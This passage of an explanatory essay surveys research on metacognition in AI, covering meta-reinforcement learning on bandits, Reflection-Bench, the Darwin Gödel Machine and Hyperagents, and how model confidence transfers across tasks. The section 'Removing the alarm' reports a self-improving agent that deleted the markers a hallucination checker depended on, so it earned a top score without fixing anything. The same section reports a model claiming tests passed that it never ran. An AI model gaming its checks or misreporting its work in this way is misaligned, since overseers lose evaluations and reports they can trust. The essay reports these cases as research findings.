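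Staying on the left would produce 64 wins on average, and this plan produces about 66.4. Someone who knew from the start which arm was better would average 70.9. With eight pulls left, the plan does only as well as staying on the left, and with fewer it does worse, so a good agent has to consider how many pulls remain as well as what it has seen.

Nobody programmed such calculations into the networks. After training on 20,000 machines, Wang and colleagues' network, with only 48 hidden units, did better than two standard algorithms and worse than the Gittins index. The Gittins index scores each arm by its record and by the value of what the agent could still learn from it, and is the best possible strategy when rewards shrink steadily in value over an unlimited future. Duan and colleagues got similar results, averaged over 1,000 machines in each row of the table. Thompson sampling, also in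 the table, draws a plausible payout for each arm from the current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw.

| Machine | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

On the hardest machine, RL² fell well short of the Gittins index. When the researchers instead trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore carry out a better strategy than the one the outer loop had found.

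In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the agent gave up immediate reward to get information. One of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the rest gave 1. An eleventh arm never gave more than 1, but the size of its reward revealed which arm gave 5. With five pulls, an agent that searches the ten arms one by one earns 11 on average, while one that starts with the eleventh earns about 20.5. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and then went straight to the best one.

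### Why the training approximates Bayes' rule

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why a network can learn to do this without being given a theory of probability. Suppose the training data are sequences of coin tosses, each from a coin with a different random bias. The network has to predict the next toss but is never told the bias. Among all the sequences that begin with three heads and a tail, about two-thirds continue with heads. A network that learns to predict well will therefore give heads a probability of 2/3, the same answer Bayes' rule gives.

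In general, the best prediction averages the predictions of all possible tasks, weighting each by its probability given what has happened so far:

*P*(next | past) = sum over tasks *m* of *P*(*m* | past) × *P*(next | *m*, past)

The network never has to compute this sum, because the training examples already occur in the right proportions. The same reasoning applies to choosing actions, where the best strategy for a given distribution of tasks is called Bayes-optimal. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states that the result holds only if the network can represent the best strategy and training fully converges on it.

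*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks for which the best strategy could be calculated exactly. The trained networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from that strategy. The researchers then compared the networks' internal states with those of a Bayes-optimal agent, which on a two-armed bandit needs to remember only the wins and losses on each arm (3, 1, 0 and 0 in the earlier example). They trained a second network to translate the first network's states into such counts and back, and checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs.

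Translating from the network to the ideal agent worked very well, but the reverse sometimes worked less well. The researchers suspect that the network stores more than it needs. For example, it may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently, although both contain two heads and one tail. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that matched the ideal agent's fairly well, probably because an untrained network with a large hidden state retains nearly all of its input. The matching outputs are therefore better evidence than the matching states.

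### Unfamiliar tasks

A strategy can be ideal for one distribution of tasks and poor for another. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on machines with two linked arms, where one arm's payout probability was always 1 minus the other's. After three wins and a loss on the left arm, such an agent should expect the right arm to pay only a third of the time, so it has no reason to try it. If the arms were independent, the same strategy would ignore an arm that has a one in three chance of being better.

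Training on linked arms made agents worse on independent ones, and agents trained on independent arms failed to take advantage of the link when there was one. Some skills carried over between more similar machines. Agents trained on payouts of 25 and 75 per cent did about as well on payouts of 40 and 60 per cent as agents trained on those. Training on the 40 and 60 per cent machines transferred less well to the others.

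A reflective agent might notice that its assumptions no longer fit and become more careful, but standard meta-training gives an agent no special reason to do this. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes the resulting agents as ambiguity-neutral, meaning they act in new situations as if they knew the odds. Suppose one bag holds 50 red and 50 blue balls and another holds an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first bag, but an agent that considers every mixture equally likely values a single bet on either bag the same. Changes to the training made agents sensitive to ambiguity, so a network can learn to respond to its lack of knowledge, but only if it is trained to do so.

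Another way to deal with unfamiliar tasks is to train on so many tasks that few remain unfamiliar. DeepMind tried this with its Adaptive Agent (AdA), described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA trained in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Many had hidden rules, such as a yellow sphere and a black cube turning into a purple cube when they touch. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and AdA had up to six per task during training. It kept its memory between attempts but lost it when the task changed.

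With its weights fixed, AdA solved new tasks that people had written by hand, and it adapted about as fast as trained human players. It first explored, then found a solution, then improved it. Ordinary recurrent networks could not adapt in this world. AdA needed an attention-based memory, which let it retrieve particular past events. A separate program chose AdA's training tasks, favouring those at the edge of its ability, so AdA did not decide what it needed to practise.

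AdA shows that fast adaptation can cover a very large family of tasks. But the new tasks took place in the same world as the training tasks, with the same kinds of objects and rules, so the experiment doesn't show that AdA could apply its way of experimenting to, say, a card game.

### Language agents

A language model already adapts to its prompt without changing its weights. Its pre-training resembles meta-learning because each document has its own subject and style, and the model can predict later words better by using earlier ones. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to train language agents explicitly to learn from one attempt to the next.

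*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) presents LaMer, a training method that rewards an agent for results over a series of attempts. In Minesweeper, agents trained this way succeeded more often than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and tried a wider variety of moves. They also gained more from extra computing time after training, partly because an agent gains little by repeating a failed attempt and these agents varied theirs more. An agent can make better use of extra attempts in this way without being able to judge when more thinking would help.

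*MAGE* (2026) comes closer to what people usually mean by reflection. Its agent plays a series of games against the same opponent, writes a reflection after each game, and keeps these notes in memory for the next. Reflexion (2023) used similar notes but did not train the model to write better ones. *MAGE* trains the model on the result of the last game, which rewards notes to the extent that they help the agent win it. The agent can lose the first game on purpose to find out how its opponent responds and still receive the full reward.

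This addresses one weakness of Weatherhead and colleagues' experiment, where models wrote advice to themselves that hardly improved their next attempt. But a note can be useful without describing the agent's own play or reasoning, for example if it only says that the opponent always attacks on the left.

### Does the agent monitor itself or the task?

The best evidence that meta-trained agents regulate their own learning comes from another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, in which the payout probabilities changed during play, slowly on some machines and quickly on others. A simple learner updates its estimate of an arm's payout by

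new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

where α is the learning rate. If the old estimate is 0.6 and the arm pays nothing, an α of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 0.54, and an α of 0.5 lowers it to 0.3. A high rate suits a machine that changes quickly, because old results soon become irrelevant. The agent had to work out from its rewards which kind of machine it was playing. When the researchers fitted this formula to its choices, they found a higher α on the machines that changed quickly. The agent also did better than a learner with the best fixed rate.

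Researchers who study people have called something similar metacognition. *Reinforcement learning establishes a minimal metacognitive process* reports that the same punishment made people learn movements faster or slower, depending on how learning affected their results. On this view, a system has minimal metacognition if it monitors how well its learning is working and adjusts how much it learns.

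Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, propose that the brain also uses meta-reinforcement learning. In their account, the chemical messenger dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, which then learns new tasks quickly through its own activity. They recreated six neuroscience experiments with a recurrent network. One was Harry Harlow's experiment from the 1940s, in which monkeys repeatedly chose between two unfamiliar objects, only one of which hid food. After practising with many pairs, the monkeys guessed on their first try with a new pair and chose correctly from then on. The network learned to do the same with images it had never seen.

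The comparison supports the idea that brains and networks can both learn to learn. It is weaker evidence of reflection, because the monkeys only had to remember which object had hidden the food, not think about how they were learning.

The main objection is that the agent may be tracking only the task. The counts 3, 1, 0 and 0 describe what the slot machine has done. The change in learning rate could come from an estimate of how fast the machine changes, without any representation of the agent's own learning. An observer with the same record of pulls and payouts could calculate the same beliefs with the formula above, so these beliefs fail the test for privileged access.

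A count of zero for the right arm arguably also describes the agent, because it shows what the agent has not yet found out. This may be enough by the less demanding of the two standards that Proust describes, which only requires a signal of uncertainty to guide behaviour. To test for more, researchers could secretly alter the agent's memory during a task, for example by turning three remembered wins into one. An agent that monitored only the machine would carry on with the false count, but one that monitored its own learning might detect that its expectations had become unreliable before the machine gave it any new evidence.

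Wang and colleagues urge caution about inferring a mechanism from behaviour. In a two-stage task, their agent's choices showed a pattern that neuroscientists usually take as a sign of planning. A simpler learner can produce the same pattern if it represents the situation in a suitable way, and Wang and colleagues suspect that their network did this.

The method also limits what an agent can reflect on. The chess teacher thought back over a month of games and discovered that she neglected endgames. A standard meta-trained agent loses its memory when a task ends, so it cannot discover that it explored for too long on each of the last thousand machines. The outer loop can correct this habit, but its designers chose the tasks, the rewards and the fixed procedure it follows.

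### Reflection-Bench

*Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts seven tests from cognitive psychology for language models, covering abilities such as memory, prediction and updating beliefs. The last test, called meta-reflection, uses a two-armed slot machine to look for the ability to step back from a failing strategy. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The arms swap roles after a fixed number of pulls, and the model isn't told. In the easier version, the model plays 20 blocks of two pulls each, and the arms swap between blocks.

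Most models followed the rule "stay after a win, switch after a loss". The table shows what this rule does if the first guess is right.

| Pull | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm that pays | Left | Left | Right | Right | Left | Left | Right | Right |
| Model's choice | Left | Left | Left | Right | Right | Left | Left | Right |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

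From the third pull on, the model loses every other time, which is no better than random guessing. Each switch is a sensible response to the last result, but the rule keeps failing in the same way. A player who looked back over a dozen pulls could see the pattern and win every time after that.

None of the 16 models found the pattern. They included o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newest came out around the beginning of 2025, so the result doesn't show what current models can do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average on the other six tests, 68.78 out of 100.

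A card-sorting test revealed a related problem, with many models continuing to sort by shape even when feedback showed that this was wrong. The models had to work out from the feedback whether to match cards by shape, colour or number, and the rule changed without warning every 12 cards. Average accuracy was 80 per cent while the rule was shape, 44 per cent when it changed to colour and 26 per cent when it changed to number. When the rule returned to shape, accuracy rose to 76 per cent.

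These failures suggest that the models didn't use repeated errors to reassess their strategy. Success on the slot machine would be harder to interpret, because the pattern is in the machine, and a model could continue "left, left, right, right" like any other repeating text. Meta-reinforcement learning could probably train a small network to anticipate the swaps too, and the network would then win from early on without ever detecting a flaw in its own strategy.

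## Do self-improving systems examine how they improve?

In meta-reinforcement learning, the designers write the outer loop and the agent cannot change it. A self-improving system changes its own code, weights, prompts or training to perform better, and in principle it could also change the outer loop.

Suppose a program uses a language model to summarise court cases. It might rewrite the model's instructions, store notes on past cases, edit the code that splits up long documents, or retrain the model. It might also change how it looks for improvements, for example by studying its last fifty summaries instead of only the latest one. Meanwhile, the goal, the test that scores the summaries and the rule for keeping or discarding a new version may all stay as the designers left them. The more of these things a system can examine and revise, the better it does on the test of scope.

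### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite any part of itself. He named it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with a goal, in the form of a utility function that scores possible futures, and with axioms that describe its surroundings, its hardware and its own code. One part of the program works on tasks while another searches for proofs. The machine makes a change only after proving that

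expected utility of making the change now > expected utility of carrying on as before

Continuing to run the current code includes looking for a better change, so the proof also shows that making the change now is better than waiting. The proof searcher is part of the code, so the machine can rewrite it under the same rule. Such a machine would pass the tests for second-order representation and control by design, because it would reason about a description of itself and act on the conclusion.

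The Gödel machine is impractical because it must prove that a change will help before making it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that gains a tool for running tests. The tool may help an agent built on one language model but confuse an agent built on another, depending on how each model was trained. To prove in advance that the tool helps, the machine would have to derive the model's behaviour on future tasks from billions of weights. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible version was not possible until powerful language model agents arrived, and the systems that followed replaced proof with experiment.

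### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) evolves programming agents. Each agent consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and Python code that gives the model its instructions and tools. Because the agent's job is to edit code, it can also edit its own. A round goes like this:

1. Software picks a parent from an archive, which at first contains a single agent.
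2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of a task that the parent failed, along with the benchmark's own tests, and proposes one improvement. People wrote its prompt, and the agents cannot change it.
3. The parent adds the improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the best agents go on to a larger set.
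5. Every agent that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it does worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent depends on the share of tasks an agent has solved, *a*, and on how many working offspring it already has, *n*:

weight = 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities. With three agents in the archive, they might look like this:

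| Agent | Tasks solved | Offspring | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 × 1 = 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 11% |

Agent A is the best programmer, but the software is more likely to pick B because nobody has yet seen what B's offspring can do. Even C can be picked, since a change that lowers the score can make a later improvement possible. In the main experiment, two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their own parents.

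### What the DGM gained

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. The first agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. Its descendants could replace a single passage, and could also make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the full system and by versions that lacked one of its parts.

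| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20 | 14 |
| Full system | 50 | 38 |
| The first agent writes every change | 39 | 28 |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30 |
| Only the latest agent survives | 23 | 14 |

In a version where the first agent wrote every change, about 60 per cent of the gain remained, so most of the gain did not depend on the agents getting better at improving themselves. Some of the rest may come from extra spending, since the full run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the other version cost about $10,000.

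The Polyglot scores in the table also overstate the gain, because they come from the same tasks that the system used to choose parents. An agent can get the highest score in a large archive partly by luck on those tasks. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, a gain of 16.5 points instead of 24.

The improvements carried over to new conditions, but unevenly. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved there. The agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent. An agent evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all of them. When the researchers switched the underlying model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 per cent, against 19 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, however, the evolved agent scored only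 about one point higher than the first agent with either of two Claude models. All these tests measure how well the finished agent writes code, not whether it would also be better at improving an agent for another kind of work.

### Removing the alarm

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed, though it had not run any. The researchers had the agent's code attach special markers to real tool calls. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the result was fabricated.

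One agent reached the highest possible score, 2 out of 2, after two modifications. It had ignored instructions and removed the markers the checker relied on, so the checker found nothing. Another agent made real progress on the problem and scored 1.67. The researchers had hidden the checker's code because agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code.

A programmer who understood the purpose of the markers would know that removing them solved nothing. The model may have had this information too, but the archive ranks agents by score and does not record what the score is meant to measure. The DGM's own procedure therefore could not have detected that it was rewarding the wrong thing, and the researchers found the problem by reading the code.

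### What each system may edit

Other systems differ in which parts can be edited and which stay fixed. STOP (2024), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, starts with a short program that asks a language model to improve other programs. It then applies this program to itself and judges each version by the quality of the programs it produces. In SEAL (2025), by Adam Zweiger and colleagues, a model writes its own training material, updates its weights on it, and receives a reward if it then does better at a task. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) rewrites programs for a problem that people specify and keeps those that do well on an automatic test. Google used it to speed up part of the training of Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve runs on, but people chose that problem.

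Some successors of the DGM changed how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which edits its tools while working on a task. In both cases, people still wrote the procedure that determines what counts as progress.

In the DGM, o1's fixed prompt determined how the system looked for improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by combining, in one program, a part that does the task and an editor that can rewrite the whole program, including itself.

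| System | What it may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | all its code, given a proof | the goal it starts from |
| STOP | the program that improves programs | model weights and scoring |
| SEAL | model weights | tasks, reward and training method |
| AlphaEvolve | programs for a given problem | the problem and its test |
| DGM | the agent's tools, prompts and workflow | model weights, o1's prompt, choice of parents and benchmark |
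| Hyperagents | the same, plus the editor | model weights, tasks, scoring and, in the main experiments, choice of parents |

### Can a better improver work elsewhere?

Zhang and colleagues ran their system simultaneously on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. They then moved the evolved programs to a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. This time they stopped the editor from changing itself, to measure how good it already was. The table shows the median gain in grading accuracy after 50 rounds.

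| What the new run started with | Gain |
|---|---|
| Original task part and original editor | 0 points |
| Evolved task part, original editor | 10 points |
| Original task part, evolved editor | 62 points |
| Evolved task part and evolved editor | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the editor, which had never worked on mathematics. This is direct evidence that a system improved how it improves itself, and that the change helped on a new kind of task.

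Few studies directly compare a self-improving system's earlier and later improvement procedures. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a swap test, which applies both procedures to the same starting system with the same budget and compares the successors they produce. The paper examines 90 studies whose authors describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four had run such a test. Only 22 per cent of the 90 had repeated the whole process at least twice and checked the results.

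The *Hyperagents* test matched the number of rounds but not the amount of computing, since an evolved editor may call its language model more often in each round. The original agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the 62-point gain may come from fixing that. When Zhang and colleagues let the editors change themselves again and ran the system for 200 rounds, the original program nearly caught up despite the evolved ones' large head start. It reached 61 per cent and they reached 64, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

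#### Notes on earlier versions

The system began keeping records of its own development without being told to. In its notes on one run, it recorded that generation 55 judged 63 per cent of papers correctly but was too harsh, and that generation 64 was better balanced, at 61 per cent. It proposed combining the rigour of generation 55 with the balance of generation 64. Accuracy then fell to 52 per cent in generation 66, which accepted 94 per cent of papers. The system attributed this to an over-correction in the previous generation, and planned to set explicit grounds for rejection and to reject borderline papers by default.

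This resembles the chess teacher's review of her month of lessons more than anything in the earlier experiments does. The system compared its past versions, explained a failure and planned its next change accordingly. It worked from logs that any engineer could have read, so the notes are not evidence of privileged access.

It is less clear that the notes made the difference. Zhang and colleagues inspected the code and credited such features for the success on mathematics, but they did not test the notes separately. One test would be to falsify them, for instance by swapping the records of generations 64 and 66. If the next changes were just as good, the notes were not controlling them.

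The researchers also tried letting the system rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run it soon adopted a standard rule for slot machine problems, which adds a bonus for options it has rarely tried:

score = past performance + *c* × √(log(total offspring + 1) / (own offspring + 1))

Here *c* sets the size of the bonus. Some versions also increased exploration when progress stalled. The average test score was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the system's own rules and 0.53 with the human-designed rule, though these differences were not statistically reliable. The formula probably came from the language model's training text, but the model did recognise that it suited its own search.

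### Does improvement require self-understanding?

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that a system can't keep improving across many kinds of task unless it manages its own learning. They list three abilities and illustrate them with an athlete who takes up a new sport. The athlete knows that she has good endurance but poor agility (metacognitive knowledge), chooses which drills to do and in what order (planning), and notices when practising alone has stopped helping and she needs a coach (evaluation). Metacognition is intrinsic when the agent makes these decisions itself and extrinsic when they follow a procedure written by people. An agent's metacognition can start from human instructions and still count as intrinsic if the agent makes the decisions as it learns.

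They see two problems with fixed procedures. One is that a procedure may not suit a new task. STaR, a 2022 method, trains a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning led to the right answer, so it doesn't work for tasks where nobody knows the right answer. The other is that a system can outgrow its procedure, for example when its ability to produce answers improves faster than its ability to check them.

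Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, controlled part of its own learning. It chose its own tasks based on what it could already do, and it outperformed a version that followed an expert's curriculum. But it always learned in the same way, by storing new skills as code. Liu and van der Schaar concluded that "few, if any" systems tried to revise how they learned.

*Hyperagents* has since made that verdict out of date. The system's editor tracks what its versions do well and badly, compares generations and changes its own way of making changes. Its planning is much more limited, because it cannot choose its tasks or decide to retrain the language model. The results also fit Liu and van der Schaar's first objection to fixed procedures. The original DGM had a median score of zero on the conference papers, while a version whose prompts people had rewritten for the new tasks scored 59 per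 cent. The hyperagents reached 71 per cent, but their lead over the customised version was not statistically reliable, so their clearest advantage was that nobody had to rewrite the procedure for them.

A system's description is a poor guide to how much it examines the way it improves. *VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) presents a "reflective runtime" that watches another agent and represents events in that agent's logs as emotions such as frustration. When one of VIGIL's own diagnostic tools crashed, VIGIL identified the faulty line from the error message and suggested two repairs. Cruz calls this self-repair, but a person made the repair, and fixed thresholds, such as a frustration score of 0.4, determine what counts as a problem.

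#### The case for blind selection

Birds evolved wings without understanding flight. Similarly, a system that tries many changes and keeps those that work can improve without knowing anything about itself. If only one change in 20 helps, 80 attempts have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one that does:

1 − 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.98

The DGM's results support this reply. Giving weaker agents a chance to become parents raised the SWE-bench score by about ten points, and no agent needed to know about this rule. Liu and van der Schaar themselves suggest that selection among many agents could develop metacognitive skills. Selection and self-understanding can therefore work together, and a rising score does not show how much either contributed.

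Selection works best when tests are cheap. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. If one change in 20 helps, finding a good one takes 20 tests on average, or $7,000. A system that understood its weaknesses well enough for one change in four to help would need four tests on average, or $1,400. When each trial takes months, as it does when a company trains a new model, trying changes blindly soon becomes impractical.

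Selection also depends on the test being right. Chen and colleagues mention a robotics study in which new skills kept passing their tests even though the robot never completed the task itself. More rounds of the same selection would not reveal such a mistake. A person or some part of the system has to check whether the test still measures what it should. None of the modern systems in the table can change its scoring.

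### Who reflects in a research laboratory?

Recursive improvement can run through researchers, AI agents, automatic tests and computing equipment together, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, so it does not require one AI to rewrite itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that people already use agents extensively to speed up or automate parts of AI research. Existing self-improving systems have done well in programming and some other fields, but the paper describes how well they can make frontier AI research more efficient as unclear. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how research was accelerating at one company.

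The speed of a company's research depends on its people as well as its AI systems, and the people can question any part of the process. Suppose a company drops a benchmark because its models have learned to game it. If a researcher noticed the problem, the reflection was human, even if agents wrote all the code for the replacement. If an agent noticed that its own rising scores no longer meant anything and proposed a better test, it did part of the reflecting. The company might progress equally fast in both cases, so its speed doesn't show whether the agents reflected.

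People involved in the research can also misjudge their progress. In May, a review by METR (2026) found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because previous research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Records of decisions would be more informative. For each change in its research methods, a laboratory could record who found the fault in the old method, who proposed the new one, and whether anyone checked the reasoning before the new method was adopted.

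## Does self-monitoring carry over from one kind of task to another?

If a laboratory let AI agents question its methods, the agents would need to judge their own work on kinds of problems that nobody had trained them to judge. Most evidence so far covers one kind of task at a time, such as trivia or mathematics, so it can't show whether agents could do this.

Researchers have several ways to test whether self-monitoring carries over between tasks. They can check whether the models that judge themselves well on one task also do so on another, train a model to judge itself on one task and test it on others, or look inside the network for a signal that plays the same role across tasks. The first method provides the weakest evidence, because newer models tend to be better at most things, so separate abilities could improve together.

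Suppose researchers train two models to rate their confidence in arithmetic answers, then test them on other subjects. The table shows made-up AUROC scores, which measure the chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one.

| Subject | Both models before training | General capacity, after training | Narrow capacity, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
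| Law | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Cooking | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The two models look the same in arithmetic and differ only in subjects they weren't trained on. Even good scores in law and cooking would need a further check. If long questions tend to be hard in every subject, a model could learn to be less confident about them. That rule would transfer well, but the model would be relying on the length of the question rather than assessing its own knowledge.

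### How general is metacognition in people?

Perfect transfer would be too strict a standard, since people would probably fail it. Psychologists usually measure people's metacognitive efficiency (M-ratio) on two tasks, such as comparing images and remembering words, and check whether those with a higher M-ratio on one also have a higher M-ratio on the other. *Thinking about thinking*, an analysis of brain-imaging studies, describes the results as mixed, and *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder* reports that a review of such studies found them inconclusive. According to *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, the result depends on which tasks researchers compare.

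Small samples may explain some of the disagreement. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* calculates that a study with 20 subjects would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only a quarter of the time. By the same method, a study with 181 subjects would detect it about 98 per cent of the time. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) suspected that earlier studies had missed a shared ability because they were too small or because their tasks differed in structure and difficulty, so they gave 181 people four tasks with the same format.

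Brain imaging also suggests that people's self-monitoring is partly general and partly specific to the task. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* found that 24 people judged their memory more efficiently than their perception, whether the task used shapes or words. Regions along the brain's midline seem to carry a confidence signal common to different tasks, while part of the prefrontal cortex carries signals specific to one task, according to the wider evidence summarised by Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They cite a 2023 paper by Mazancieux and others that calls this "weak domain-generality". A language model with one signal shared across many tasks and several specialised ones would resemble people in this way.

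### Confidence in different subjects

Cacioli also used his measure to test how informative confidence is in separate subjects. The table covers trivia questions on six subjects and shows the percentage by which the models' token probabilities reduced uncertainty about whether an answer was correct.

| Subject | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct | Mistral 7B, instruct | Gemma 2 9B, instruct |
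|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 26 | 14 | 15 | 8 |
| Geography | 28 | 24 | 18 | 8 |
| History and politics | 30 | 24 | 19 | 14 |
| Arts and literature | 32 | 31 | 21 | 19 |
| Sport | 27 | 35 | 21 | 13 |
| Pop culture | 33 | 35 | 30 | 28 |

In all four models, confidence was least informative about science and technology. The two Llama columns come from the same network before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning had no consistent effect on the overall score, which fell from 30 to 26 per cent on these questions and rose by about one point on another set. But the tuned version's scores varied much more across subjects, from 14 to 35 per cent, compared with 26 to 33 for the base version. A single pair of models isn't enough to show that tuning caused this, and Cacioli's corrected marking still marks some right answers as wrong.

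For *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), Cacioli asked 33 models 1,500 multiple-choice questions and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in applied subjects such as law, medicine and accounting (AUROC 0.75) and worst in formal reasoning and natural science (about 0.66 in both). Easier questions don't simply explain this gap, because the models were least accurate in the applied subjects. Cacioli suggests that an applied question often depends on one piece of knowledge that a model either has or lacks, whereas a formal argument can go through several plausible steps to a wrong answer. This is a guess, since he did not examine the models' hidden states.

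The ordering describes the average model, but we can infer little from it about any particular one. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, the models' overall scores correlated strongly between the halves (0.87), but their profiles across the six groups of subjects barely did (0.16). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the widest gap, scoring 0.89 in applied subjects and 0.49 in natural science, which is no better than guessing. The margins of error for these two scores don't overlap, but luck probably explains part of the gap because it is the widest of 33.

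The way a model is asked about its confidence can matter as much as the subject it is tested on. Twenty of the models had also taken *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, which asked them after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Using corrected scores, Cacioli found no correlation between models' performance on the battery and how informative their numerical confidence was in the atlas. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95 per cent of its correct answers in the battery, yet its numerical ratings were among the better ones, with an AUROC of 0.77. Three Gemma 3 models showed the opposite pattern. The tasks and the form of the confidence judgement both differed, so the comparison can't show which was responsible, and a sample of 20 could miss a moderate correlation.

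### Multiple choice and short answers

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate. The results include one of the clearest apparent failures of self-monitoring to carry over between tasks. According to an interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, eight of 11 models improved their accuracy by delegating on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers. One might expect the reverse, since people often know at once whether they remember a fact but have to work on a problem before they can tell whether they will solve it.

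The two sets differ in content and format, so Ackerman made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when they could see the options, and models did much worse on the science questions without options. This could mean that models need to see the right answer to judge whether they know it.

But the gain in accuracy also depends on how readily a model delegates. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right and its teammate gets half of all questions right. If the model delegates 30 questions it would have got wrong and 10 it would have got right, the team gains 15 right answers and loses 5, a net gain of 10. If it delegates only four questions, the team gains just two right answers even if the model would have got all four wrong, and a gain that small can't be distinguished from chance.

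Ackerman found problems of this kind on SimpleQA. GPT-4o delegated too rarely, and Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet delegated too often. In the game, DeepSeek's model often gave wrong answers to questions it had earlier answered correctly. Such changes hurt performance more on short-answer questions than on multiple-choice ones, because a guess among four options has a one in four chance of being right, while a guess at an obscure name is almost always wrong.

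Ackerman therefore also correlated the models' decisions to answer or delegate with whether they had answered the same questions correctly beforehand. By this measure, most models showed some self-knowledge on each of the four sets, and the differences between sets were much smaller. The highest correlation was 0.32. Five models still showed an effect on all four sets after Ackerman controlled for some visible signs of difficulty.

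The correlation also depends on a model's tendency to delegate. In the example above, it would be 0.58 for the model that delegates 40 questions and 0.25 for the one that delegates four. Still, the gap between eight models and two seems to come largely from how models acted on their confidence, and the underlying signal carried over between formats better than their decisions did.

### A sense of difficulty that models share

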